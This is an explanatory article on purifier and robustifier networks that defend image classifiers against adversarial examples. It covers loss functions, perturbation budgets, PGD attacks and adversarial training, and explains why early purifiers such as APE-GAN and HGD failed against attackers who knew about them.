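# Purifying networks that add defensive perturbations before a classifier

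## What is a purifying network defending against?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker can often make it fail by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) includes a photograph of a bagel that one classifier labels a piano after an invisible alteration. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have known about the problem since about 2013 and have proposed many defences.

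One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it. This network makes a small change to the picture, called a *defensive perturbation*, which is meant to let the classifier label the picture correctly despite an attack. A *purifier* works on pictures that an attacker may already have altered, while a *robustifier* works on clean pictures so that later attacks fail.

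### Scores, probabilities and two ways to measure them

A classifier computes a score for each class, which can be any number, and picks the class with the highest score. Most classifiers then convert the scores into numbers that look like probabilities using the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a picture of a cat gets the scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. These outputs add up to one, but a classifier that gives its answers 0.70 is not necessarily right 70% of the time.

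The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class $y$:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\ln p_y .$$

Here the loss is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$. If the animal had been a dog, the same output would have given a loss of $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$. Computing the loss therefore requires the true label, which is provided with each training picture.

Prediction entropy needs no label. It measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes:

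$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

For the cat picture, the entropy is about 0.80. With three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when the probabilities are equal. If an attack shifts the output to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the cross-entropy loss for the true class, cat, rises to 3.00, while the entropy drops to 0.39. The prediction is now more certain but wrong, so a defence that uses low entropy as a stand-in for a correct answer can fail.

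### The worst case within a budget

A perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change a picture. A digital picture stores the brightness of each pixel, in each of three colours, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, at all pixels at once. The budget is written as a fraction because programs usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. In symbols, the attacker adds a change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget and the norm is the size of the largest single change. Some papers limit the Euclidean length of the change instead.

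Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that limits on the size of a perturbation match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may have no reason to keep the change small. They still defend these limits as well defined, and argue that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The limit must also be low enough that classification remains possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could classify reliably.

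Two figures describe how a system performs. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked pictures that the whole system, including the purifier, classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy means little without the budget. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one network scores 92% on clean pictures from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes), 80% at a budget of 2/255, and 43% at 8/255.

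Ordinary training aims at a low *risk*, the expected loss over pictures $x$ and labels $y$ from some distribution $D$. Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with adjustable weights $\theta$:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

A low average is compatible with terrible results on particular inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, therefore work with the *adversarial risk*, which replaces each picture by the worst one within the attacker's budget:

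$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

With a purifier $g$ in front of the classifier, the quantity inside becomes $\ell(f_\theta(g(x+\delta)), y)$. The attacker still chooses $\delta$, but $x+\delta$ must now be misclassified after passing through $g$.

The perturbation that maximizes the loss is hard to find. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 whole-number choices for each, or up to about $10^{3780}$ pictures. The loss also has more than one peak, so an attacker who climbs it may not reach the highest. For networks built from ReLUs (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, which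 means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that random noise in the weights does not make every case easy, so the hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. That theorem concerns the worst networks an adversary could design, and the problem may be easier for typical trained networks.

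Exact answers are sometimes possible for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested one classifier of handwritten digits at a budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test pictures and proved that none exists for the rest. But the method has not scaled to the networks people use. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on this year's contest for verification tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness. At a budget of only 2/255, the winning tool left 14% of the test pictures undecided after 1,000 seconds on each.

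In practice, researchers run an attack and measure the resulting loss. The change it finds is one of the allowed changes, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. As Uesato and colleagues stress, every attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk. The measured robust accuracy, in turn, equals or exceeds the true worst-case accuracy. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the measured and true risk the model's *obscurity* to that attack, and for some defences it has turned out to be very large.

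The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite its name it climbs when an attacker uses it, because the attacker wants a high loss. It goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
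3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

One round, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back, reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big).$$

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds of the attack with a step of 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. To test how much the random start matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the plain classifiers they tested, though they admit that isolated higher peaks could exist. It doesn't automatically apply to a classifier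 with another network in front of it, because the gradients of that combination may be far less informative.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most studied defence uses no second network. *Adversarial training* changes the classifier's own weights so as to lower the adversarial risk directly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

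The attacker solves the inner problem and the defender solves the outer one. Training alternates between them. For each batch of pictures, the program runs PGD against the current classifier, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked pictures fall steadily during training.

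Adversarial training aims to minimize the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss over allowed perturbations. PGD only finds a lower bound on this loss, so training with PGD minimizes that lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues contrast this with certified training, which minimizes an upper bound and can therefore provide a guarantee. Either objective can be used to train a purifier as well as a classifier.

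Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With seven rounds of PGD, every weight update needs seven extra gradient computations. Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average loss of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

It is less settled why robustness should reduce accuracy. Mądry and colleagues explain it geometrically. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the points, and a straight line may do. A robust one has to keep its boundary clear of a box around each point, with sides set by the budget. A straight line that separates the points can easily cut through these boxes, in which case the boundary has to bend. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports wide agreement that these more complicated boundaries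 carry over less well to new pictures. A second explanation, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) traces to work by Ilyas and colleagues, is that some patterns in the pixels predict the class well but break under tiny changes. A robust classifier has to give up these patterns and the accuracy they brought. Neither explanation shows that the loss is unavoidable in every task, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) points to theoretical work that casts doubt on whether it is.

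Purifiers are appealing in large part because a separate network that could undo attacks would let the owner of a good classifier keep its weights and clean accuracy. But the purifier also receives clean images, usually with nothing to mark them as clean, and any harm it does to them lowers the clean accuracy of the whole system.

### Who acts when, and who knows what

Adversarial training happens before any picture arrives, and the attacker then faces a finished classifier. With a purifier, the attacker alters the picture first, the purifier alters it again, and the classifier receives the result. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as removing the perturbation at the moment of use, without retraining the classifier.

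A robustifier can be used only when the defender has the picture before the attacker does. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a user who uploads a photograph to a website while an attacker intercepts it on the way. The user can alter the photograph before sending it and delete the original. Within a limited budget for changes, the defender looks for a picture close to the original that the classifier will still get right after any change within the attacker's own budget. Moon and colleagues optimise each picture separately instead of training a network to do it, but the defender still acts first. Because users seldom label their photographs, the method uses the classifier's own answer in place of the true label, so it reinforces the mistake if that answer is wrong.

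What the attacker knows matters as much as the order of moves. An *oblivious* attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know about the purifier, and so looks for the $\delta$ that maximises $\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$. An *adaptive* attacker knows both networks and maximises $\ell(f_\theta(g(x+\delta)), y)$, the loss of the full system. The adaptive attacker could also choose the oblivious attacker's $\delta$, so an optimal adaptive attack does at least as much damage to that system. Real attacks may not find the maximum, so a poorly optimised adaptive attack can be weaker than a simple oblivious one.

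Some attackers have only partial knowledge of the defence or access to it. *Keep It Real* (2025) includes an attacker who can run pictures through the purifier but cannot compute gradients through it, and calls this "gray-box". Moon and colleagues instead use "grey-box" for an attacker who does not know the defence exists. Against a robustifier, an unaware attacker treats the altered photograph as the original, while an informed one tries to guess the original and searches around that guess, because Moon and colleagues count the attack as successful only if the result stays within budget of the true original.

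Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an oblivious attacker, one unaware of the defence, "an absolute bare-minimum". They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They do allow a defence some secrets. A purifier may draw fresh random noise for every picture, provided the attacker knows what kind of noise it is, but it may not rely on a fixed hidden pattern that an attacker could work out by querying the system.

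Collaert and colleagues take the oblivious case more seriously. They argue that many deployed systems run classifiers whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker may study the classifier at leisure but have little contact with the system around it. This is true of some attackers, but robust accuracy measured this way holds only until somebody finds out about the purifier, which may happen soon if the defence is published.

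## How does a network produce a defensive perturbation, and what can the perturbation do?

Purifiers and robustifiers can share one design. The network takes in a picture and outputs an array of the same size, with one number for each brightness value. A squashing function turns each number into a change smaller than the defender's budget. The program adds these changes to the picture and passes the result to the classifier.

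Write $z_j$ for the network's output at position $j$ and $\epsilon_D$ for the defender's budget. Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, compute the change for their robustifier as

$$\delta_j = 2\epsilon_D\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}} - \frac12\right).$$

The fraction is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An output of 0 does not change the brightness. With a budget of 8/255, an output of 2 raises the brightness by about 6/255, and no output, however large, raises it by more than 8/255. The bound therefore holds for every picture, including kinds that were not in the training data.

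Training starts from the same gradient as PGD, but backpropagates it through the sigmoid to the purifying network's weights and updates only those weights. Clipping the perturbation at the budget would make the gradient zero wherever the perturbation had hit the limit, while the sigmoid only shrinks it there.

Once trained, the network produces a perturbation in one pass per picture, without needing a label. Attackers had already used the same idea for its speed. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to produce an attack in one pass, either by adding a change to the picture or by redrawing it. Their squashing function keeps pixels in the valid range but doesn't limit how far they move, so training also penalizes distance from the original. For one network that redraws handwritten digits, making the penalty ten times lighter raised the attack's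 success rate from 69% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals. The penalty discourages large changes without ruling them out, so a network trained this way has no perturbation budget that can be stated in advance.

### Adding a change or redrawing the picture

A network that redraws has to reproduce the whole picture, including everything the attacker left alone. An additive network starts from the picture it was given and only has to work out the correction. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared the two on photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. Their redrawing network squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. Their additive network estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts it, with no cap on the size of the correction. They trained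 both to bring the pixels as close as possible to those of the clean original. All the attacks were oblivious, some computed against the classifier in use and some against a different one. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Clean | Same classifier, 4/255 | Same classifier, 16/255 | Other classifier, 4/255 | Other classifier, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
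| Redrawing | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 48.8 |
| Adding | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |

The additive network loses little accuracy on clean pictures, but it hardly helps against attacks aimed at the classifier in use. Redrawing the picture helps much more against these attacks but loses 18 points on clean pictures, probably because the narrow layer removes fine detail along with the attack. The additive network also has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a perturbation instead of redrawing.

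Closeness to the clean original in pixels is evidently a poor guide to whether the classifier will recover. At the smaller budget, the redrawn pictures were about twice as far from the clean originals as the attacked pictures were, yet the classifier got many more of them right. The additive network reduced the distance by about a fifth, but accuracy barely improved.

### Small changes that help

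Could a small change raise a classifier's accuracy at all, even with no attacker about? Yoo, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Butterfly Effect*, set out to show that it could, and presented their work as the first attempt. They trained two networks around a fixed classifier. A *generator* produces the change $\delta_i$ for picture $x_i$. A *discriminator* $d$ predicts, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the classifier will label the changed picture correctly. Set $c_i = 1$ if it does and $c_i = 0$ if not. The discriminator's loss, and then the generator's, are

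$$L_d = \tfrac12\sum_i\Big[c_i\,\big(d(x_i+\delta_i)-1\big)^2 + (1-c_i)\,d(x_i+\delta_i)^2\Big],$$

$$L_g = \tfrac12\sum_i\big(d(x_i+\delta_i)-1\big)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_1 .$$

In each round, the program runs the classifier on the changed pictures, trains the discriminator on the outcome, then adjusts the generator to push the discriminator's output towards 1. Yoo and colleagues prove that the best discriminator for a given generator outputs the probability that the classifier is right, so the generator is in effect trained to increase an estimate of that probability. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises the total size of the change over $N$ pictures but doesn't limit the change to any single pixel.

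The gains were large for weak classifiers. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-50 classifier trained from scratch went from 61% to 84.9% accuracy, and a VGG16 classifier went from 52% to 92.4%. Most of the gains were small for classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, for example, went from 92.0% to 93.6%.

This pattern arises because half of the generator is a network trained on ImageNet, so it brings information that a classifier trained from scratch on STL-10 never had. Yoo and colleagues describe the perturbation as a summary of a large external dataset. They also noticed that the changes made to pictures of foxes look alike, and look different from those made to pictures of bugs. The generator seems to recognise the animal and mark the picture in a way the weaker classifier can detect. This improves the classifier's accuracy but is not evidence of robustness,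 and Yoo and colleagues never attacked the improved pictures. When they instead rewarded the generator for causing wrong answers, the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fell from 92% to 5%.

A helpful perturbation is very easy to find when the true label is known. *Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reversed a gradient attack so that each step lowers the loss on the true class. With a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 13/255), 100 steps raised three classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet from between 72% and 76% to 100%, and their average confidence in the true class rounded to 1.000. A far larger budget made the content of the pictures unrecognizable to people, but accuracy still rose, to between 78% and 92%.

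Nearly every picture, including those the classifier gets wrong, has a close neighbour that the classifier gets right. But the search for these neighbours used the correct class, so the result doesn't show whether a network without the label could find them. Kim and colleagues measured only accuracy and confidence, without any attack. They also looked for a single change that would help many pictures at once, which was much harder to find. An attacker's universal pattern only has to push each picture out of its correct region, in any direction, while a helpful one has to move every picture into its own correct region. This is a good reason to use a network that computes a separate change for each picture.

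In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note that someone who controls every pixel could presumably just write the correct class into the picture. They study a case where the defender knows the class because the defender makes the object. They design a patch for each class, which the defender sticks on the object. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 31.7 points under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. None of these corruptions comes from an attacker looking for the worst case.

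In *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the true label, as Kim and colleagues did, to raise the classifier's confidence on each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They did attack the strengthened pictures, using 40-step PGD. At an attack budget of 0.01, VGG16's accuracy was 59.2% on the strengthened pictures and 1.4% on the originals.

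Some of their other results give reason to doubt the attack. For a classifier called MobileNetV2, accuracy under PGD was 71.7% at a budget of 0.01, 72.4% at 0.02 and 72.5% at 0.04. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a working attack should lower accuracy further. An attack that takes only one big step reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 34.1% at 0.04, so its robust accuracy at that budget is at most 34.1%. Strengthening the pictures probably does make them harder to attack, since accuracy without the defense was always far lower, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Pestana and colleagues also designed patches and textures for computer models of objects such as cars and traffic signs. They scored these by the classifier's confidence from different viewpoints and in different light, without an attacker.

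The *Perturbation Rectifying Network* works on pictures that an attacker has already altered. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built it against attacks that add one fixed pattern to every picture. They placed the network in front of a frozen classifier and trained it on clean and attacked pictures so that the classifier's prediction would match its prediction on the clean version. Because the training target is that prediction rather than the true label, the network isn't meant to correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The network outputs a rewritten picture, with no stated limit on the change. A separate detector examines the difference between the network's input and output, and the rewritten picture goes to the classifier only if the detector finds signs of an attack. Akhtar and colleagues had found that rewriting clean pictures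 can lower accuracy by 1 to 2%.

For each classifier and each way of measuring a pattern's size, the experiment used 25 patterns. Twenty were for training, expanded to 250 by combining them, and five were for the test. Half of the test pictures carried one of the five. In the best case, the defended classifier reached 97.5% of its accuracy on clean pictures. An undefended classifier would have scored very roughly 60% on this measure, because half of the pictures were clean and the patterns changed the classifier's answer about 80% of the time or more. The recovery is still substantial, but it was weaker when the test patterns came from a different classifier than the training patterns, with 73.8% as the lowest figure.

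All of these attacks were oblivious, meaning they were computed against classifiers alone. Akhtar and colleagues concede in a footnote that gradients pass through the rectifying network and the classifier together, so stronger attacks become possible if the network is not kept secret. They expected their detector to catch such attacks more easily, but their tests included none.

### Moving before or after the attacker

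A two-class classifier for three-pixel pictures can show why the order of moves matters. It multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and subtracts 0.4 to get a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. A picture from the positive class with pixels 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 has a score of $1.0 - 0.6 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the classifier is right by a margin of 0.2.

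Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that the worst change to a linear classifier moves every pixel by the full budget, against the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values:

$$\epsilon\sum_j |w_j| = 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.35 .$$

With thousands of pixels in place of three, the sum becomes large even though each change stays tiny, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why invisible changes suffice. The same arithmetic holds for a defender who moves every pixel the other way. With equal budgets of 0.1, the possible orders of play come out like this:

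| Moves | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Attack | 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Defence | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Defence, then attack | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Attack, then a defence that follows the score | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.50 |

A defender who moves first raises the score to 0.55, and the attack then brings it back to its starting value. If the defender moves second, the attack has already lowered the score to −0.15. With only the classifier's score to go on, the defender concludes that the picture belongs to the negative class and strengthens that answer, which lowers the score to −0.50 and is worse than doing nothing. In deep networks the harmful direction varies across the input space, so the attack and the defence won't cancel exactly.

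Frosio and Kautz write that "the first actor to move has a significant advantage". In this example, the advantage comes entirely from information. A defender who moved second but knew the true class would add 0.35 to −0.15 and also finish at 0.20. The attack has corrupted the evidence about the class, including the classifier's score.

Moving second would be a problem for the defender even with a better rule. The attacked picture, with pixels 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, might equally be a clean picture of the negative class. A purifier that applies a fixed rule must treat the two identically because it receives the same numbers. It can help only if it has information that the classifier doesn't use.

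Suppose that in every genuine picture the second pixel is exactly 0.1 brighter than the first, and that in the attacked picture the gap is 0.3. A purifier built on this rule shrinks the gap evenly from both sides, to 0.5 and 0.6, and the score becomes 0.15, which is back on the correct side. Clean pictures already obey the rule, so the purifier leaves them unchanged. An attacker who knows about the purifier gains nothing by widening the gap and can only darken all three pixels together. That lowers the score by 0.15 and leaves 0.05, so the attack still fails. Real photographs follow no rule this exact, and a network has to learn their regularities from examples. The Perturbation Rectifying Network used extra information about what universal patterns look like. That is more fragile than a fact about genuine pictures, because an attacker can choose a different kind of pattern.

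Perturbing a picture before an attacker does can entrench a classifier's mistake, as can happen with the method of Moon and colleagues. If the classifier had wrongly given the clean picture a score of −0.2, a robustifier that follows the score would have pushed it to −0.55. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had the same accuracy on clean pictures, 86.72%, with and without their robustification. A robustifier network can in principle do better. Frosio and Kautz's network receives no label when in use, but its training loss was computed from true labels, so it may learn to recognise some of the pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

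## Why did the first purifiers fail against attackers who knew about them?

Most early purifiers came from the same recipe. The defender runs an attack against a finished classifier $f$ to get an attacked copy $x'$ of each clean picture $x$, then trains a second network $g$ to turn $x'$ back into $x$. With $d$ for some measure of distance, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'),x)\big],\qquad x'=x+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

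The formula for $x'$ does not include the purifier $g$, so the defender can prepare all the attacked pictures before training, and they stay the same as the purifier changes.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested a purifier on handwritten digits. It was an autoencoder, a network that redraws its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, and it learned to restore attacked digits and leave clean ones alone. It corrected at least 90% of the errors the attacks had caused, even when the attacks were generated using a classifier it had not seen in training.

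Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as one longer network. The average distortion needed to fool one classifier fell from 0.095 without the autoencoder to 0.038 with it, so the purifier made the attack easier for someone who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned to restore pictures without information about how the classifier would use them. They reported this failure three years before the purifiers that made the approach popular.

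### Three versions of the recipe

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, judged each restored picture by its pixels and also by a discriminator $D$. This is another network, which learns to tell clean pictures from restored ones and outputs the probability that a picture is clean. For a picture with $n$ pixels, the purifier's loss is

$$L = 0.7\cdot\frac{1}{n}\|g(x')-x\|_2^2 + 0.3\,\big[1-\ln D(g(x'))\big].$$

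The pixel term penalises differences between the restored picture and the original, and the discriminator term rewards restored pictures that the discriminator classifies as clean. All the attacked training pictures came from FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a single step.

On ImageNet, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 raised the classifier's error rate to 72.9%, and APE-GAN brought it down to 40.1%. On clean pictures, APE-GAN raised the error rate slightly, from 22.9% to 24.0%. On digits, it almost fully restored accuracy at a budget of 0.3, cutting the error rate from 96.3% to 2.8%, but it was less effective above the budget used in training, leaving an error rate of 21.0% at 0.4.

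Shen and colleagues also tried an attack that searches for the smallest Euclidean change that fools the classifier. It caused errors on 99.7% of the ImageNet pictures, and APE-GAN reduced this to 26.1%, a better result than against the cruder FGSM. This is less impressive than it looks because the attack stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, leaving the picture just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance may push it back.

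Liao and colleagues had found that a purifier trained on pixel distance barely helped against attacks on the classifier in use. They traced the reason through the classifier layer by layer. The purifier removed much of the attack's pixel noise, but the remainder grew at each layer, and near the output the disturbance was almost as large as if nobody had purified the picture. Their answer was the high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD. The network still predicts the attacker's noise, $\hat n$, and subtracts it, but the loss compares what the classifier computes from the two pictures:

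$$\hat x = x'-\hat n(x'),\qquad L=\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$ of the classifier. One version of HGD uses the last convolutional layer, whose features the classifier uses to compute its scores, and another uses the scores themselves. Neither version needs labels, because the target is the classifier's response to the clean picture. For training, Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked pictures from 30,000 clean ones, using FGSM and a repeated form of it against three classifiers, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

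Training the same network with the new loss, which was guided by scores instead of pixels, raised its accuracy against attacks on the classifier in use from 20.0% to 75.2% at 4/255 and from 13.8% to 69.2% at 16/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 76.2%, half a point below that of the bare classifier. When Liao and colleagues left 250 of the 1,000 classes out of training, HGD still reached 73.9% and 65.7% on images from those classes, so it had learned something about the attacks that did not depend on the class.

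The restored pictures were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked pictures were. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD removes part of the attack and also adds a defensive perturbation of its own that helps the classifier, although it wasn't designed to add one.

HGD also won the defence contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, ahead of 106 other teams. The organisers tested each defence against 156 attacks submitted by other entrants, who did not know which defences they would face. HGD scored 0.953, and the runner-up scored 0.924.

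In 2020, Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the defended classifier from training altogether, so that one purifier could protect many systems. Their Neural Representation Purifier, or NRP, relies on a fixed network $F$ that had already learned to recognise ImageNet pictures. Let $d_F(a,b)$ be the average difference between the features that $F$ computes from pictures $a$ and $b$. The training attack starts from random noise and looks for the change within the budget that makes $d_F(x',x)$ as large as possible. The purifier then learns to make the same distance small again:

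$$L = d_F(g(x'),x) + 0.01\,\|g(x')-x\|_2 + 0.005\,L_D .$$

The term $L_D$ comes from a discriminator, as in APE-GAN. Unlike APE-GAN, Naseer and colleagues' method computed new attacks for every batch of images. But it aimed these attacks at $F$, which never changes, so they still didn't account for the purifier.

In the headline result from Naseer and colleagues, NRP cut an attack's success rate to 31.9%, compared with 82.6% for HGD, at a budget of 16/255. They made the attack images using an ensemble of other classifiers, then tested them on an adversarially trained classifier behind each purifier, so the attack targeted neither the purifier nor the classifier in use. HGD was also a weaker baseline than APE-GAN, another earlier purifier, which held the success rate to 74.5%.

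Naseer and colleagues tested their purifier, NRP, against an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker trains a similar purifier by the same method, attacks that copy together with a classifier, and tries the resulting pictures on the real system. Against one classifier, this attack succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary transferred attack without a purifier. This test was harder than those HGD and APE-GAN faced in their original papers, but the attacker never computed gradients through NRP itself.

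The recipe has a weakness even against unaware attackers. In *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker's perturbation, unlike random noise, depends on the picture, so a network trained to remove it overfits to the patterns of its training attacks. In their tests with the classifier ResNet-101 at 16/255, HGD had an error rate of 4.8% under FGSM, which was among its training attacks, and 47.5% under TI-DIM, a later attack designed to carry over between classifiers. JPEG compression had error rates of 25.3% and 51.0%, so HGD lost most of its advantage over it under TI-DIM. NRP had a higher error rate than HGD under FGSM, at 9.3%, but a much lower one under TI-DIM, at 22.2%.

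### Attacking both networks at once

APE-GAN, HGD and NRP are ordinary neural networks with no randomness when in use, so an adaptive attacker can run a standard attack on the purifier and classifier together. Since the attack is standard, it is rather surprising that purifier designers took so long to try it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke APE-GAN in the year it appeared, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They used an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and modified only its loss, to include the purifier. The attack succeeded on every picture they tried, both digits and CIFAR-10. With the purifier in place, the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on digits and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is proportionally large, but 0.72 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers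 in a picture is only about 3/255 for each.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the attack caused the purifier to amplify the changes made to the pictures. The attacked pictures were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before purification and 5.8 after it, and faint lines from the attack became more pronounced.

HGD was broken just as quickly. In February 2018, Uesato and colleagues reproduced its 75% accuracy on ImageNet under an oblivious attack at 2/255, then ran PGD through both the purifier and the classifier and got 0%. Two months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018) repeated the test at 4/255 in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using the code and trained networks that Liao and colleagues had released. Unmodified PGD again reduced accuracy to 0%, and it could make the system output any wrong class the attacker chose, with 100% success.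 Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy at the same budget, so their result depended entirely on the attacker not knowing about HGD.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, found the same on handwritten digits, where classifiers are usually easier to defend. With HGD, accuracy was 1.3% under a PGD attack on the whole system, compared with 1.6% for the classifier alone. HGD raised accuracy against single-step FGSM, but only from 41.1% to 57.1%.

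Part of the confusion came from the word "white-box". Liao and colleagues used it for attackers with full access to the classifier, but admitted in a footnote that these attacks should be called oblivious. Athalye and Carlini replied that researchers had defined the oblivious attacker only to study an extremely weak opponent. According to Li and colleagues, many papers claimed white-box robustness after testing only against oblivious attacks. Despite the re-tests, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes HGD as making classifiers more robust to white-box attacks.

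*NCIS* (Cha, Ko and colleagues, 2021) defends the oblivious test on practical grounds, as Collaert and colleagues do. It argues that an attacker who had the weights of a company's purifier would already have broken into the company's systems, which would be a bigger problem than a fooled classifier.

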